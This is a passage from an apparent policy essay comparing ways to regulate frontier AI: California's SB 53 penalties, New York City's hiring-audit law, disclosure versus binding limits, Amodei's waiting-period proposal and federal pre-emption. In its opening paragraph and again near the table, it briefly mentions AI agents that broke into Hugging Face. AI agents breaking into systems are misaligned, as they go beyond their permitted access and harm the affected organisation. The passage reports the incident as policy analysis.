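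The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over the release has become public. California has moved faster over the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, the day the accord was signed at the White House, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces the state's November lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It is much easier to bring a case over an attack with an identifiable victim than over a disagreement about what a company's own policy means.

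Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. OpenAI could have rewritten the disputed passage before the release and published its reasons, and nobody could then have accused it of breaking the framework. The Codex dispute still showed one advantage of the law. Before 2026, an outside group that caught a developer departing from its policy could only complain. Such a complaint now describes a possible violation of the law, and the company has to defend its reading of the policy.

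Two changes would make such disputes easier to settle. An agency could review each framework before it takes effect, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, and ask what unclear sentences mean while they are still easy to fix. Legislators could also require courts to read ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with insurance policies. This rule might lead developers to promise less, so it would work best alongside minimum standards.

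### What a violation costs

For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is very little:

$50 billion ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ $95,000 a minute

The company takes in $1 million in revenue about every ten and a half minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.5 billion for this company, or about 11 days' revenue. California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations, at $1 million each, to fine it the same amount.

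The maximum penalty therefore depends on how a court counts violations. If a developer releases a model without a required safeguard and leaves it on sale for 90 days, a court might find one violation or 90. If each day counted, the maximum would be $90 million, which is large enough to concern a board of directors. A drafter can settle this with one sentence specifying whether each day is a separate violation.

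Regulators seldom impose maximum fines, so the maximum is a poor guide to what companies will pay. A finding that a developer broke its safety framework could also cost it far more than the fine, by helping people who sue it or by alarming business customers. But this would happen only if the state brought a case. The date when fines become enforceable also matters, since many developers published their EU training-data summaries only when that date was near.

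### New York City's hiring law

New York City's disclosure law for algorithms took effect before any frontier AI law existed. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have them audited every year for race and sex bias. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

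The audits centre on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices.

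The other 95% may not have broken the law. Local Law 144 covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. An employer that lets a recruiter overrule the software can decide the law does not apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have decided they were exempt.

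The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints in two years, since applicants rarely know that software has rejected them. It had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

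Frontier developers should be easier to police than New York's employers, because there are far fewer of them and their products are well known. The EU's results support this to some extent, since well over half of the models thought to need a training-data summary now have one. But SB 53 does not require developers to explain why they consider a model exempt, and the same gap did the most damage in New York. Requiring a short statement claiming the exemption would help, because a company that wrongly considered itself exempt would then have made a false statement that an official could check.

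### The arguments side by side

| Approach | Main argument for it | Main objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promises | Companies can start within weeks and adapt as the science changes | They can drop a promise once it becomes expensive | Bad publicity discourages retreat, though it did not save the pause pledges |
| Company-written rules that the law enforces | Rules fit each developer, and legislators need not choose the tests | Developers gain by promising little | An agency can set minimum standards |
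| Binding disclosure | Every developer must answer the same questions | Companies may file empty reports or claim to be exempt | Exact questions and random checks make both harder |
| Binding limits | Only a limit can stop a dangerous model before it does harm | Officials may block the wrong models or abuse their power | Published criteria, short deadlines and appeals reduce both risks |

Supporters of voluntary measures can point to real achievements. Developers invented system cards and safety frameworks before any legislature asked for them, and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach contained far more than SB 53 would have required. Voluntary disclosure also avoids the constitutional problem of compelled speech. Binding rules might lead companies to publish only what the law requires, if their lawyers start to advise against publishing more.

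Under voluntary commitments, companies decide what to tell the public. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued after the summer's incidents that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting with a power to investigate. The record supports Arnold, particularly on incidents. A company has the most reason to withhold information after an embarrassing accident, which is when that information is most useful to others.

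If a law requires only disclosure, a developer can truthfully report that it is about to release a dangerous model, and the law gives nobody the power to stop it, however large the penalties for failing to report. Whether governments should have the power to block releases depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose a three-month delay costs a developer $3 billion, and the disaster that officials fear would cost $1 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it removes a risk of more than 0.3%. Someone who puts the risk at one in 50 will want the power, while someone who puts it at one in 100,000 will think it wasteful. Current tests can't settle which estimate is right, and much of the disagreement about binding limits comes from this uncertainty.

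### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed binding limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block training it judged too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his plan would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

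The waiting period is the most unusual part, and it would slow development. If a developer produces a much stronger model every 180 days and can do nothing useful towards the next one while it waits, the cycle would stretch to between 240 and 270 days, slowing progress by a quarter to a third. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because the developer could use older models in the meantime. The wait would give outsiders time to examine a model before the developer uses it to build the next one.

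David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. That suspicion is reasonable whenever a market leader asks for regulation, but it only partly fits this plan, because the burden would fall on Anthropic and other frontier developers, not on start-ups. A waiting period also gives slower rivals a chance to catch up, which a company trying only to protect its lead would have little reason to seek.

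The power to block training deserves more suspicion than a disclosure requirement, because officials could use it to favour particular companies. The Straits Times reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who attended the September meeting at the White House, and Anna Brockman together gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. There is no evidence that the money gained them anything. But a company has more reason to seek influence with officials when they decide case by case than when every developer must answer the same fixed questions. The risk of capture is therefore a stronger argument against giving officials discretion than against requiring disclosure. A legislature that lets officials block training should require them to publish their reasons and let a court review them quickly.

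RANE, a risk advisory company, objects to the June federal restrictions on different grounds, arguing that they could slow American innovation and hand Chinese developers a victory. This is a reasonable objection to any limit that applies in only one country, and it becomes stronger the longer the limit delays a release. It barely applies to disclosure, because filling in a form does not delay a release.

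California's SB 27, which would make developers publish monthly figures on their computing resources, shows how disclosure can prepare for limits. If legislators later wanted to cap the share of computation that a developer devotes to AI systems doing AI research, they would need these figures first. Wan and colleagues ask companies for similar information in their index, and computation is among the subjects on which companies disclose least. A monthly figure might reveal to competitors that a large training run had begun, so the bill's drafters could let companies publish after a delay while giving the state the figures at once.

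### Federal pre-emption

Congress could pre-empt many of the state rules, meaning that a federal law would override them. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a White House proposal to do this without creating a new regulatory body. The proposal had not become law by July. Two later congressional drafts would override only some of the state rules.

The case for a single national rule is strong. A model trained in one state goes on sale in every state at once, and 50 different definitions of a frontier developer would mostly create legal work. A federal agency could also hire scarce experts without competing with California for them, and could work more easily with intelligence agencies.

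But if Congress cancelled the state laws without putting a single binding rule in their place, the United States would be left with an accord that has no penalties and a framework that only the government and its chosen companies can read. Officials could still pressure developers through export controls and private requests, and developers would not know the rules. The public would lose the reports that SB 53 now requires.

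Supporters of pre-emption often answer that federal rules will follow. Legislators can hold them to this by writing the law so that it overrides state rules on each subject only when an equivalent federal duty takes effect. California's incident reporting would then continue until a federal office began receiving the reports.
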